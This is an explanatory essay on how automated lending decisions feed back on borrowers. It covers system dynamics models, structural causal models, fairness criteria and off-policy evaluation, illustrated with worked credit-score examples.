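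Perdomo and colleagues build this distinction into their definition. They assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. This rules out outside changes such as recessions, so they can attribute every change in the data to the model. A real bank faces both kinds of change at once and sees only their combined effect.

When a change comes from outside the system, retraining on recent data is usually sensible, because the model did not cause the change it is learning. In a loop, retraining feeds the model's own effects back into it. The hospital that sees fewer readmissions could conclude that its patients have become healthier, when its own extra care is the reason. To find out, it would have to compare them with similar patients whose care did not depend on the prediction. Fybish and Susnjak note that some researchers propose deliberately setting aside such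 a group, which means withholding help from people whom the model considers at risk.

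## System dynamics as a way to model automated decisions

To separate its own effects from those of a recession, a bank needs a model of how the effects of its decisions feed back to it. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system dynamics in the 1950s to address a similar problem in supply chains, where inventories and orders kept swinging up and down and puzzling the managers responsible for them. Forrester, who had worked on control systems and early aircraft simulators, used a simulation to trace the swings to the managers, who, as Martin and colleagues recount, had failed to allow for the feedback effects of their own decisions. He published this work as *Industrial Dynamics* in 1961 and later modelled cities and the world economy in the same way.

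### Drawing the loops

Modellers often begin with a causal loop diagram, a drawing of variables joined by signed arrows. A plus sign means the two variables move in the same direction if everything else stays the same, as when more payments lead to a higher credit score. A minus sign means they move in opposite directions, as when more defaults lead to a lower score. The arrows stand for causes, and Naugle, Langarudi and Clancy (2023) say in *What is System Dynamics Modeling?* that modellers generally leave out mere correlations. A postcode correlated with late payment would therefore get no arrow unless living there makes it harder to pay.

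Martin and colleagues' diagram of credit-score lending has two loops:

- average credit score → (+) loans received → (+) borrowers → (+) payments made → (+) average credit score
- average credit score → (+) loans received → (+) borrowers → (+) loan defaults → (−) average credit score

A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs, including zero, and balancing if it has an odd number. Each minus sign reverses the direction of a change, so two cancel out, while a single one makes a rise in a variable push that variable back down. The first loop above is therefore reinforcing and the second is balancing. A balancing loop can still be harmful, because the second one limits defaults only by damaging people's credit until they can no longer borrow.

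A double bar across an arrow marks a delay. Martin and colleagues put one between payments and the credit score, because a good record takes time to build. Delays can make a balancing loop overshoot. For example, a bank that tightens its cut-off when defaults rise is reacting to loans it made a year or two ago. It may keep tightening after its new loans have become safe enough, then see very few defaults and loosen too far.

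The diagram has no numbers, so it cannot show which loop is stronger. For that, the modeller has to turn it into equations.

### Stocks, flows and time steps

The modeller first decides which variables accumulate. A stock is a quantity that builds up or drains away, such as the water in a bathtub, and a flow is the rate at which it does so. Schoenberg and Swartz, in *Building More Robust System Dynamics Models Through Validation*, suggest telling them apart by imagining that time stops. One could still measure the water in the tub, but nothing would be coming out of the tap. Martin and colleagues' lending model has two stocks, the number of borrowers and their average credit score. New loans add borrowers, while repayments and defaults remove them.

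Every feedback loop must contain at least one stock. Naugle and colleagues explain that without one, a change would travel round the loop instantly, and a variable would need several values at once.

The number of borrowers at time t is the number at the start plus everything that has flowed in since, minus everything that has flowed out:

N(t) = N(0) + ∫₀ᵗ [r(s) − p(s) − f(s)] ds

Here r is the number of people receiving loans per year, p the number paying them off, and f the number defaulting (f for "failure to pay"). If q is the chance that a borrower eventually pays off the loan, and T is the average length of a loan in years, then

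p = N × q / T  and  f = N × (1 − q) / T.

A computer approximates the integral in small steps. It works out the flows from the current stock, assumes that they stay constant for a short time Δt, and updates the stock:

N(next) = N(now) + Δt × (r − p − f)

Take a bank with 200 borrowers that makes 100 new loans a year. Its loans last five years on average, and 70% of borrowers pay them off. (All these figures are invented.) In the first year, 200 / 5 = 40 borrowers leave, of whom 28 have paid off their loans and 12 have defaulted. With steps of one year, the first four years look like this:

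| Year | Borrowers at start | New loans | Paid off | Defaulted | Borrowers at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 28.0 | 12.0 | 260.0 |
| 2 | 260 | 100 | 36.4 | 15.6 | 308.0 |
| 3 | 308 | 100 | 43.1 | 18.5 | 346.4 |
| 4 | 346.4 | 100 | 48.5 | 20.8 | 377.1 |

The number of borrowers eventually levels off at 500, when 100 leave each year and 100 arrive. By then, 30 people default each year instead of 12. Defaults rose because the stock of borrowers grew, while each borrower's risk stayed at 30%. Someone watching only the defaults might wrongly conclude that borrowers had become less reliable.

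The size of the time step affects the answer. With half-year steps, the bank has 257 borrowers after the first year instead of 260. With monthly steps it has 254.8, and the exact answer is 254.4. Martin and colleagues used monthly steps.

### Two ways to lend more

Martin and colleagues imagine a lender that wants to make more profit and give more people access to loans. Its software suggests either lowering the required credit score or giving longer loans to people with lower scores. The simulation runs for 20 years, and the lender adopts one of these strategies in year 10. In the first strategy, it lowers the required score from 400 to 200, on a scale with a maximum of 850.

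The lender's profits rise almost identically under both strategies. To study the effect on borrowers, Martin and colleagues split them into two groups that differ only in their chance of paying off a loan, 0.8 for group A and 0.6 for group B. Both groups start with an average score of 550. With the lower threshold, group A's average score rises, group B does badly, and the gap between them widens. Both groups have higher scores with longer loans than with the lower threshold, and the difference is larger for group B, so it remains behind group A but by less.

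Martin and colleagues attribute the first result to the two loops in their diagram. A lower threshold quickly brings in more borrowers, and because the chance of repayment stays fixed in each group, defaults rise too. Each default carries a large penalty, and group B has more defaults, so the reinforcing loop helps group A and hurts group B.

The second strategy adds a new loop. When a group's score falls, its members get longer loans, which slows the rate of defaults and gives them more time to build up credit through monthly payments. In signs, the loop is

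average credit score → (−) loan length → (−) defaults per year → (−) average credit score,

which has three minus signs and is therefore balancing. It pushes a falling score back up, and it acts most strongly on the group with the lower score.

### Checking the explanation against the equations

The paper's appendix lists the equations, so the explanation can be put to the test. After some rearranging, the yearly change in a group's average score S is

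(N / 10,000) × [0.04 × (850 − S) − 0.25 × D × S],

where N is the number of borrowers, 10,000 the population, and D the fraction of borrowers who default each year. The first term in the brackets is the gain from payments, which shrinks as the score approaches 850. The second is the loss from defaults.

N multiplies the whole bracket. If the lender lowers the threshold, N goes up, and the score moves faster, but towards the same level as before. That level is where the bracket equals zero:

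S = 34 / (0.04 + 0.25 × D)

If loans last ten years on average, 2% of group A's borrowers and 4% of group B's default each year, and the groups' scores approach 756 and 680. The published curves may settle at different scores, because the appendix leaves the loan length out of the default rate, although the main text uses it for repayments. N is a common factor either way. The gap therefore comes from the different default rates, which the modellers chose. The reinforcing loop through loan approvals makes the gap open sooner but does not make group B's scores fall indefinitely.

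Martin and colleagues' graph supports this reading. The curves with no intervention are hard to see because they nearly coincide with those for the lower threshold. Nearly all of the widening would therefore have happened without the lower threshold. One reason may be that the printed approval formula approves 99.97% of applicants with a score of 550 before the threshold is lowered, which leaves almost nobody else to admit. The formula may be misprinted, however. If one plus sign were a minus sign, lowering the threshold would raise approvals from 76% to 99.7%, which fits the reported increase in profit better.

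Longer loans change where the scores settle, because they reduce D. But part of their benefit comes from delaying defaults. Suppose the bank in the table has settled at 500 borrowers and then doubles the average length of its loans to ten years, for existing borrowers as well as new ones. Defaults immediately fall from 30 a year to 15. Fewer borrowers now leave than arrive, so the stock of borrowers grows, and defaults grow with it.

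| Years after the change | Borrowers | Defaults per year |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 500 | 30.0 |
| 0 | 500 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 550 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 826 | 24.8 |
| 20 | 939 | 28.2 |
| Long run | 1,000 | 30.0 |

The bank ends up with as many defaults as before, spread over twice as many borrowers. The average score can still improve, because more people are making payments for each default. But anyone who stops the simulation too early will overestimate the improvement.

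This matters for Martin and colleagues' result because the loans in their model become very long. A group with a score of 550 gets loans 4.6 times the usual length under the printed formula, so a ten-year loan lasts 46 years. The simulation ends ten years after the change. If the score stayed at 550, about 20% of these loans would have ended by then, compared with 63% of ten-year loans, so most defaults on the longer loans would not have happened yet.

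The profit calculation has a related weakness. It assumes the average borrower pays $1,000 a month, which adds up to $120,000 over ten years and $552,000 over 46 years. The model has no stock for the amount people owe, so it cannot show whether the longer loans are larger, more expensive or unrealistic.

### What the model leaves out

The two repayment probabilities stand for everything the model leaves out, such as income and education. Martin and colleagues set them by hand and keep them fixed for all 20 years, although in real life one default can make the next more likely. The model therefore cannot explain why group B repays less often, or show whether a lending policy could change that.

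*A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (Lam, 2024) connects this choice to politics. People on the left tend to attribute differences between groups to outside circumstances, while people on the right tend to attribute them to individuals' behaviour. Lam argues that circumstances and behaviour can influence and reinforce each other, which makes it hard to assign blame. A model with two fixed probabilities leaves out this interaction.

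The fixed probabilities also make the lower threshold look safer than it probably is. Lenders use a threshold because they expect people below it to repay less often, but in this model, people who qualify only under the lower threshold are just as likely to repay as the existing borrowers in their group.

In a stock and flow diagram, a small cloud at the end of a flow marks the edge of the model, beyond which the modeller tracks nothing. New borrowers enter from one cloud, and those who repay or default leave through others. A default lowers the group's average score, but the person who defaulted has no further effect on the system. The model also leaves out people who stop applying after a refusal and families who have to support a relative who has lost access to credit.

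In the printed equations, a number equal to half the population also applies every year, however many people already have loans. If nearly everyone were approved and loans lasted ten years, the stock of borrowers would approach 50,000 in a population of 10,000.

Martin and colleagues call the model a simplified illustration and say that modellers should question the boundaries of such models. They also encourage stakeholders to help draw them. As a single plausible case, the example is enough to show that two policies can look equally good to a lender and affect two groups of borrowers differently, but not that longer loans would help real borrowers with low scores, or by how much.

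### Does a new loop beat a new number?

Lowering the threshold is a parametric change because it gives a new value to a number already in the model. Linking loan length to credit scores is a structural change because it adds a loop. Martin and colleagues say that structural changes tend to have more powerful long-term effects, and cite Donella Meadows, a system dynamics researcher who ranked places to intervene in a system.

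The lending model is a poor test of this idea because it compares a new loop with a parameter that affects only how fast scores move. Changing a different parameter would have done much better. If the lender doubled the length of every ten-year loan, regardless of credit score, D would halve, and the two groups would settle at 800 and 756 instead of 756 and 680. The gap would shrink from 76 points to 44 without a new loop. Likewise, in the earlier example of equal approvals, reducing the penalty for a default from 90 points to 50 was enough to turn group B's decline into a rise.

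Adding a feedback loop to a model can also have very little effect. Martin and colleagues' formula leaves the length of a loan almost unchanged at a score of 650, so the added loop barely affects a group whose score is already that high.

*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (Zhang and Hosoi, 2024) offers a more useful comparison because its model lets each person's chance of repaying change over time. The lender approves everyone whose chance is above a cut-off. Paying on time raises a borrower's chance by k percentage points, and paying late lowers it by c × k points. The chance stays the same for people who are refused. The loop is reinforcing because people who are likely to repay tend to become even more likely to do so.

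If k = 5 and c = 2, a borrower loses 10 points for a late payment. A borrower with an 80% chance of paying on time can then expect to gain 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, while one with a 60% chance can expect to lose 1. The table compares this penalty with two milder ones.

| Penalty for paying late | Expected change at 80% | Expected change at 60% | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points for both | +2 | −1 | +3 |
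| 5 points for both | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| 10 points at 80%, 1.25 points at 60% | +2 | +2.5 | −0.5 |

Moving the cut-off doesn't narrow the gap. If the lender refuses the second borrower, the gap still grows by 2 points, and if it refuses both, the gap stays the same. Zhang and Hosoi prove a general version of this for cases where the better-off group has at least as large a share of its members above every possible cut-off. In these cases, no single cut-off for both groups can narrow the gap between their average chances of repaying in the next round, as long as nobody's chance reaches 0% or 100%.

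Zhang and Hosoi call a change in c a "structural intervention". They mean society's structure, and suggest reducing the damage that one late payment does to a credit score, or making it easier for people in financial trouble to pause their mortgage payments. In system dynamics terms, however, c is a parameter. Their paper supports the view that changing the lender's rule may achieve little if the consequences of a late payment stay the same. Because its most effective intervention changes a parameter, it does not support the claim that changing structure is more effective than changing parameters.

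They also simulated 20 rounds to compare three policies: changing only the cut-off, reducing the penalty for everyone, and reducing it by twice as much for the disadvantaged group alone. The best choice depended on the starting distributions and on what the policymaker valued. Reducing the penalty for the disadvantaged group alone was often best when overall repayment mattered most, while changing only the cut-off was often best when equality did. Changing the cut-off narrowed the gap by making the better-off group worse off. These rankings need some caution because the printed formula for the policymaker's satisfaction counts any change in a group's repayment rate as a gain, even a fall.

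To test this on real data, they estimated the risk of late payment for Black and white mortgage applicants in Massachusetts in 2021. White applicants had the more favourable distribution at every cut-off, so the theorem applied. If c was below 1, both groups drifted towards repaying with certainty, and the choice of policy hardly mattered. If c was above 1 and policymakers could reduce it substantially, the best policy was to reduce it for everyone. But they estimated risk from only four features of each loan and simulated the later rounds. The results also depend heavily on c, which nobody measured for these borrowers.

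### Finding the loop that drives the behaviour

The lending example shows that a plausible explanation based on loops can easily be wrong. Modellers have long checked such explanations by hand. They cut a loop by holding one of its links constant, then rerun the simulation to see what changes. In Martin and colleagues' printed equations, cutting the link from credit scores to loan approvals would leave each group heading for the same score as before, so that loop cannot be what keeps the groups' scores apart. Schoenberg (2020), in *Loops that Matter*, warns that such testing takes years of experience and can still lead to wrong conclusions.

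The loop that matters most can also change during a simulation. At the start of an epidemic, a reinforcing loop dominates, as each infected person infects others. Later, a balancing loop dominates because fewer people are left to infect. Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein (2019), in *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter*, developed a way to calculate when this change happens. They call a loop, or a set of loops, dominant if it accounts for at least half of the change in all the connected stocks over a given period.

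Their method first scores single links. Suppose z = 2x + y, and in one time step x rises from 5 to 7 while y rises from 4 to 5, so z rises from 14 to 19. If only x had changed, z would have risen by 4 instead of 5, so the link from x to z scores 4/5. The link from y scores 1/5. A link that pushes its target in the opposite direction gets a minus sign. For a flow into or out of a stock, the score is the flow divided by the stock's net change. In the first year of the borrower example, new loans score 100/60 = 1.67, and departures score −40/60 = −0.67.

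A loop's score is the product of the scores of its links, and the sign of that score shows whether the loop is reinforcing or balancing. If any link is inactive, the loop's score is zero. Dividing the loop's score by the sum of the absolute values of all the loop scores gives the loop's share of the change at that moment.

Schoenberg and colleagues tried this on a standard model of how a new product spreads by word of mouth, starting with one customer in a market of a million people. New customers tell more people about the product, which creates a reinforcing loop, but each new customer also leaves fewer people to persuade, which creates a balancing loop.

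| Time | Share of reinforcing loop | Share of balancing loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 9.5 | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| 9.5625 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| 9.625 | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| 15 | 0% | 100% |

The balancing loop becomes dominant between times 9.5625 and 9.625, when growth in the number of customers begins to slow. Earlier researchers had already shown this for such a simple model, so the test shows that the method gives the right answer in a known case.

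An older method, eigenvalue elasticity analysis, approximates the model with linear equations, breaks its behaviour down into basic patterns such as growth and oscillation, and measures how strongly each loop affects each pattern. Schoenberg acknowledges that this can reveal more than his loop scores, which describe only one run, because it also covers behaviour the model might produce from related starting points. But current software for it requires smooth equations. When Rogelio Oliva applied it to a model of service quality, he had to replace every if-then rule with a smooth approximation, which noticeably changed the model's behaviour. That is a serious drawback for modelling automated decisions, because a cut-off is an if-then rule. Loop scores don't need this approximation because they use the original equations.

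Another measure, "loop impact", applies to one stock at a time. *The Concept of Average Loop Impact as a System-Wide Measure of Feedback* (2020) extends it to give a single figure for a loop with several stocks.

Large models have too many loops to compare one by one. Forrester's model of a city has 43,722,744, according to *Finding the Loops that Matter* (Eberlein and Schoenberg, 2020). A modeller cannot pick out the important ones in advance because their importance changes as the simulation runs. Eberlein and Schoenberg therefore developed a way to search for them using the link scores from the run.

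Even a perfect analysis of this kind explains only the model. Schoenberg and Swartz stress that an expert still has to judge whether the same loops drive the real system. They would reject an epidemic model whose early growth came from a loop unrelated to infection, even if its curve matched the number of cases.

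## Structural causal models as simulators of decision rules

The stock and flow model of lending keeps track of totals, such as the number of borrowers and their average score. A structural causal model can follow one applicant at a time. It is a set of equations that each say how one variable depends on others and on chance. In outline, Creager and colleagues use these equations for lending:

- credit score = f₁(group, chance)
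- decision = f₂(score, group, chance)
- would repay = f₃(score, group, chance)
- new score = f₄(score, decision, would repay)

"Would repay" means what the applicant would do with a loan, so it has a value even for people the bank refuses. The chance terms come from outside the model and are its only source of randomness. Researchers often draw the equations as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to every variable that depends on it. (An arrow from race to credit score is contentious, as Creager and colleagues acknowledge.)

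To simulate an applicant, a computer draws the chance terms and works through the equations in order. Suppose a woman has a score of 610 and a 70% chance of repaying a loan, and repaying would add 75 points to her score. The computer draws a number between 0 and 1, and she would repay if it is above 0.3. It draws 0.45, so she would repay. If the bank's cut-off is 620, it refuses her and her score stays at 610. If the modeller changes f₂ to a cut-off of 600 and keeps the same draw, she gets the loan, repays it, and ends up with a score of 685. Nothing else has changed, so the new rule caused the whole 75-point difference.

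### Observing a decision and imposing one

A bank's records show what happened to the people it approved for loans, which can be very different from what would happen if it approved others. Suppose 200 people apply for loans and half have steady jobs.

| | Steady job | No steady job | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Would repay | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Approved | 90 | 10 | 100 |
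| Approved and repaid | 81 | 5 | 86 |

Of the people the bank approved, 86% repaid. If it had approved everyone, only 70% would have. The do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl popularised, marks the difference:

P(repay | approved) = 86%, but P(repay | do(approved)) = 70%.

The expression on the left describes the approved people in the records. For the one on the right, the modeller replaces the equation for the decision with "approved" for everyone and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes every arrow that points to the decision. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) contrasts this "hard" intervention with a soft one, which adds an amount to a variable but leaves its usual causes in place. A debt-advice scheme that raised everyone's score by 20 points would be a soft intervention.

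Banks seldom want to approve everyone, so a policy intervention, which replaces the decision equation with a different rule, is more useful. For example, the bank could approve everyone with a steady job and a random half of the others. It would then make 150 loans, and 115 borrowers (77%) would repay.

The 86% is misleading because job status is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the bank's decision and the applicant's ability to repay. In this example the bank can correct for it, because approved applicants repay at the same rate as other applicants with the same job status. In the bank's records, the two types of applicant repay at rates of 90% and 50%. Each type makes up half of all applicants, so the overall rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%.

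### When a fairness rule lowers scores

Liu and colleagues' lending model, whose formula for the change in a group's average score appeared earlier, compares policy interventions. The bank can maximise profit freely, or maximise it subject to demographic parity or equal opportunity. In their experiments, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting removes 150. In one version, the lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If ρ is the chance that an applicant repays, a loan has these average effects:

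- change in score = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150
- profit = ρ − 4(1 − ρ) = 5ρ − 4

| Chance of repaying | Change in score | Profit (repaid loan = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −37.5 | −1.5 |
| 66.7% | 0 | −0.67 |
| 75% | +18.75 | −0.25 |
| 80% | +30 | 0 |
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 |

A loan raises the borrower's score on average if the chance of repaying is above two thirds, but the lender needs 80% to break even. A lender that cares only about profit therefore refuses everyone in between, and a fairness rule that makes it lend to these people helps them on average. If the rule also makes it lend to people below two thirds, each extra loan lowers the group's average score, and eventually these losses outweigh the gains of the borrowers above that threshold. Liu and colleagues call this "active harm", because the group would have been better off if none of its members had got a loan.

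Demographic parity can push lending that far, especially in a small group. The bank chooses the shared approval rate that earns it the most, where its gain on the last loans to the larger group equals its loss on the last loans to the smaller one. Suppose the groups make up 82% and 18% of applicants, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and the last borrower approved in the larger group has an 84% chance of repaying. That loan earns 0.2 on average. Because the larger group has 4.6 times as many people, the bank will accept a loss of 0.91 on the last loan to the smaller group. The borrower who receives that loan has only a 62% chance of repaying and loses 11 points on average.

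Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with repayment rates that differed between white and Black borrowers. When a default cost the lender four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity did not, and it affected their scores about as much as unconstrained profit-seeking did. When a default cost ten times the profit, the lender needed a 91% chance of repayment to break even, and neither fairness rule lowered Black borrowers' average score.

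Equal opportunity isn't always the safer choice, because it can also make a bank lend *less* to the disadvantaged group. For example, suppose both groups have 100 applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 90% chance of repaying | 60 | 30 |
| Other applicants | 40, with a 70% chance | 70, with a 10% chance |
| Would repay | 82 | 34 |
| Approved by a profit-seeking lender | 60 | 30 |
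| Approved and would repay | 54 | 27 |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 66% | 79% |

Group B gets half as many loans as group A, but a larger share of its good borrowers get one. The cheapest way for the bank to equalise these shares is to refuse about five people in group B who have a 90% chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues prove that this can happen and attribute it to high inequality within the disadvantaged group.

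They also prove that a lender free to maximise profit never causes active harm, provided the lender needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower needs to benefit on average. In the first example of equal approvals, a borrower gains 20 points for repaying and loses 90 for defaulting, and so needs an 82% chance of repaying to benefit on average. A lender that breaks even at 80% would then make some loans that lower scores on average.

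Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank that knows how scores respond to loans could drop the fairness criterion and directly maximise the disadvantaged group's average score, up to a limit on lost profit. With their constants, the bank would lend to everyone in that group whose probability of repayment is above two thirds, if the limit allowed. They also point out that a bank may underestimate the group's ability to repay and so lend it too little, which makes a fairness rule more likely to help.

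### Borrowers who come back

A loan that loses money today may make the borrower a better customer later. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) add a second round to the model to ask whether a fairer rule can eventually cost the lender less. In this round, the same people return with their new scores and the bank applies the same cut-offs.

In one set of simulations, a default cost the lender five times the profit on a repaid loan and cost the borrower 150 points. The lender put some weight on reducing the refusal rate of the worse-off group. If it ignored fairness, its cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. Its second-round results were best with a lower cut-off, and the more a repaid loan raised scores, the lower the best cut-off was:

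| Points gained by repaying | Best cut-off for Black applicants in round two |
|---|---|
| 37.5 | about 620 |
| 75 | about 580 |
| 150 | about 550 |

This comparison overstates the benefit of the lower cut-offs because Valdrighi and colleagues count only the second round and do not subtract the lender's first-round losses on some of the extra loans. The gain also depends on which kind of fairness the lender aims for. When it aimed for equal refusal rates, it also raised the cut-off for white applicants. It then lost more on them than it gained on Black applicants, and its second-round results were best when it ignored fairness.

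Whether extra lending appears to help the lender also depends on how success is measured. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which repaying adds nothing to a score and a default removes 150 points. Lending to more Black applicants made that group less likely to repay in the second round, yet the lender's accuracy improved. This happened because the lender had previously been wrong to refuse some people who would have repaid, and refusing them became correct after they had borrowed and defaulted. The extra lending brought no improvement when the lender instead counted profits and losses on its loans.

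### Judging a new rule from old records

All these simulations assume that the modeller knows how likely each applicant is to repay. A real bank has to estimate this from records that leave out the people it refused. Creager and colleagues used the lending model to test two methods of off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under an old decision rule to estimate what a new one would do.

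The causal graph shows which variables the bank must take into account. Under the backdoor criterion, these variables must block every path between the decision and the outcome that begins with an arrow *into* the decision, and none of them may be affected by the decision. In the lending graph, the credit score and the group each influence both the decision and repayment, and taking them into account blocks all such paths. The remaining differences between approved and refused people are then due to chance, so the bank can use borrowers to learn about similar people it refused.

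Regression is the simpler of the two methods. The bank fits a formula that predicts profit from an applicant's score and group, then adds up the predictions for everyone the new rule would approve. This goes wrong if the formula fits some applicants badly. In the example with steady jobs, approving all 200 applicants would lose the bank 100, because it would gain 50 on the people with steady jobs and lose 150 on the others. But most of its past borrowers had steady jobs, and its formula wrongly predicts that 70% of the applicants without them would repay. The bank therefore forecasts a loss of only 50 on those applicants and expects to break even overall.

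The doubly robust estimator uses the old loans to correct the forecast. After some rearranging, the formula that Creager and colleagues use averages the following quantity over all applicants:

f + (C / P) × (u − f)

- f is the profit that the regression predicts under the new rule, which is zero if the rule refuses the applicant.
- C is 1 if the old decision was the same as the new rule's, and 0 otherwise.
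- P is the probability of such a match for an applicant with these characteristics.
- u is the profit that the bank actually made.

The term u − f is the regression's error, which the bank can observe only when C is 1. Dividing by P scales up each observed error to account for those the bank couldn't observe. In the example, the bank lent to ten people without steady jobs. The regression predicted a loss of 5 on them, but the bank lost 15, so the error was −10. These ten were a tenth of all those without steady jobs, so the estimator multiplies the error by ten and subtracts 100 from the forecast. The predictions for people with steady jobs were right and need no correction. The final estimate is a loss of 100, which is correct.

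The estimator is "doubly robust" because only one of its two parts has to be right. If the regression is right, its errors average zero, so wrong values of P don't bias the estimate. If P is right, the correction makes up for a wrong regression. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong. For example, if the bank had believed that it used to approve 20% of people without steady jobs, it would have multiplied the error by only five and forecast a loss of 50.

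Creager and colleagues generated sets of 10,000 applicants under an old cut-off of 620 and estimated what the bank would earn with cut-offs between 300 and 850. The doubly robust estimator had smaller errors than regression for both groups across the range. Regression did particularly badly at low cut-offs, because the bank had rarely lent to people with low scores. The team then used each method to search for the pair of cut-offs that best balanced profit and equal opportunity. The pair chosen with the doubly robust estimator achieved a better balance on new data.

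That search also required an estimate of equal opportunity, which Creager and colleagues rewrote with Bayes' rule:

P(approved | would repay) = P(would repay | approved) × P(approved) / P(would repay)

In the example, 86 of the 140 people who would repay got a loan, which is 0.86 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 61%. P(would repay), the 0.7 in this calculation, is hard to estimate because it covers everyone, including those denied loans. It was estimated as the share of borrowers who would repay under a rule that approves people at random.

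### What the old records must contain

The doubly robust estimator needs overlap, meaning that every type of applicant had some chance, under the old rule, of each decision the new rule might make. A strict cut-off violates this requirement. If the bank never lent to anyone below 620, P is zero wherever a new rule would lend to them, and no amount of data from the old rule can correct the regression there. Creager and colleagues created overlap by reversing 10% of the old decisions at random. A real bank that did this would have to lend to some people it expected to default.

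A little overlap may not be enough either. In the example, ten borrowers represent 100 people, so the estimate depends heavily on those ten. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) describes the effective sample size as an established warning sign for weak overlap. A common version divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. The 90 borrowers with steady jobs each have a weight of 1.11 and the other ten each have a weight of 10, so the 100 loans count as only about 36 equally weighted ones.

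Creager and colleagues also assume consistency, which here means that a person would respond to a loan under the new rule as they would have under the old one. They note that this can be hard to check from old records.

Hidden confounding, in which something missing from the records affected both the decision and the outcome, is harder to detect than weak overlap. Suppose the ten people without steady jobs got their loans because a relative had offered to guarantee them, and the loan officer never wrote this down. Eight of them repay, while 42 of the other 90 would. The true repayment rate for all 200 applicants is still 70%, but the bank sees 80% among its borrowers without steady jobs and estimates 85% overall. The doubly robust estimator gives the same wrong answer because both of its parts rely on the same incomplete records. This problem could not arise in Creager and colleagues' experiment,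 because they generated the data from a model in which score and group were the only confounders.

*JUBILEE* (Prado, de Jesus and colleagues, 2026) simulates this problem in debt collection with a million loans. Collectors contacted difficult cases more often, partly for reasons missing from the records. This hidden confounding made home visits look less effective than they were, and the estimators undervalued a policy of visiting by about a fifth. Several simple estimators agreed closely with one another but were still wrong. The doubly robust confidence intervals usually contained the true value when there was no hidden confounding, but mostly missed it when there was. Visiting was the best policy by cash collected, before the cost of contacting people, but in nearly every run with hidden confounding in the main comparison, the estimators failed to rank it first.

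Estimates based only on decisions the simulated company made at random avoided the large error. But there were fewer such decisions, so the intervals were about three times as wide and often left it unclear which policy was best. Prado and colleagues invented the parameters, so the simulation shows how the estimators can fail but not how often real companies face this problem.

If a bank suspects hidden confounding, it can calculate a range for the repayment rate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods in which the analyst sets a limit on how much unrecorded factors could matter. In the example, the bank might assume that the applicants it refused for lack of a steady job are at most 40 percentage points less likely to repay than those it accepted, which would put the repayment rate among all applicants between 67% and 85%. This range includes the true rate only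 because the assumed limit was large enough. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also obtains only partial answers when a decision-maker, such as a judge, knows things that the records omit. To get a single figure, it assumes overlap and that the missing outcomes do not depend on anything unrecorded.

### Running the equations forward

The bank can use the causal graph alone to choose which variables to adjust for. If it also has good records, it can estimate the immediate effect of a new cut-off without knowing the true repayment equation. To simulate several rounds, or a change that nobody has tried, it needs all the equations. Creager and colleagues ran two such experiments using the equations from Liu and colleagues' model.

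In one, they changed the credit bureau's behaviour instead of the bank's. The bureau raised every score below 600 to 600, in the hope of helping disadvantaged applicants without looking at their race. The paper prints the new equation as min(X, 600), which would lower every score above 600 to 600, but its text describes max(X, 600).

The floor has no effect if the bank's cut-off is above 600. If the cut-off is lower, everyone passes, including people who are very unlikely to repay. In the simulation, this reduced the average score of the disadvantaged group. The effect was stronger under demographic parity than under equal opportunity, because demographic parity led the bank to lend to more people with inflated scores. A real bank would probably notice the defaults and raise its cut-off above 600, after which the floor would help nobody. Creager and colleagues consider such a floor unlikely,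 since a bureau earns money from accurate scores.

The other experiment tested how much wrong assumptions matter over several rounds. Each applicant's new score became their starting score in the next round, which turns the feedback loop into a chain without cycles. The bank followed an equal opportunity rule. In one test, it set its cut-offs as if people with the same score were equally likely to repay regardless of race, although in the data they were not. In a more severe test, the simulation also used these pooled repayment rates to decide who repaid. Liu and colleagues make the same simplification in their theory, though not in their experiments.

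Neither test changed the bank's profit much, but both affected how much the groups' scores changed, especially the more severe test. In an earlier version of the paper, Creager and colleagues plot the errors over about eight rounds. Relative to the effect of one repaid loan, the errors in scores are far larger than those in profit. The profit axis runs to 0.014, or 1.4% of the 1 unit a repaid loan earns, while the score axis runs to 20 points, or about 27% of the 75 points a repaid loan adds.

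The stability of profit surprised Creager and colleagues, but it has a likely explanation. Suppose 80 people from group A and 20 from group B have the same credit score, and the bank lends to all of them.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| True repayment rate | 85% | 70% | 82% |
| Assumed repayment rate | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| True change in average score | +41.25 | +7.5 | +34.5 |
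| Forecast change in average score | +34.5 | +34.5 | +34.5 |

The forecast profit is exactly right because the errors for the two groups cancel out, but the forecast gain in scores for group B is more than four times too large. The errors cancel less fully when the groups have different cut-offs, but profit still combines both groups, whereas score changes are measured separately for each. A slightly misplaced cut-off also affects scores more than profit, because at the lender's break-even point one more loan makes no difference to profit on average but adds 30 points to the borrower's score. A bank that checked its simulation only against its profits could therefore trust a model that was badly wrong about one group of customers.

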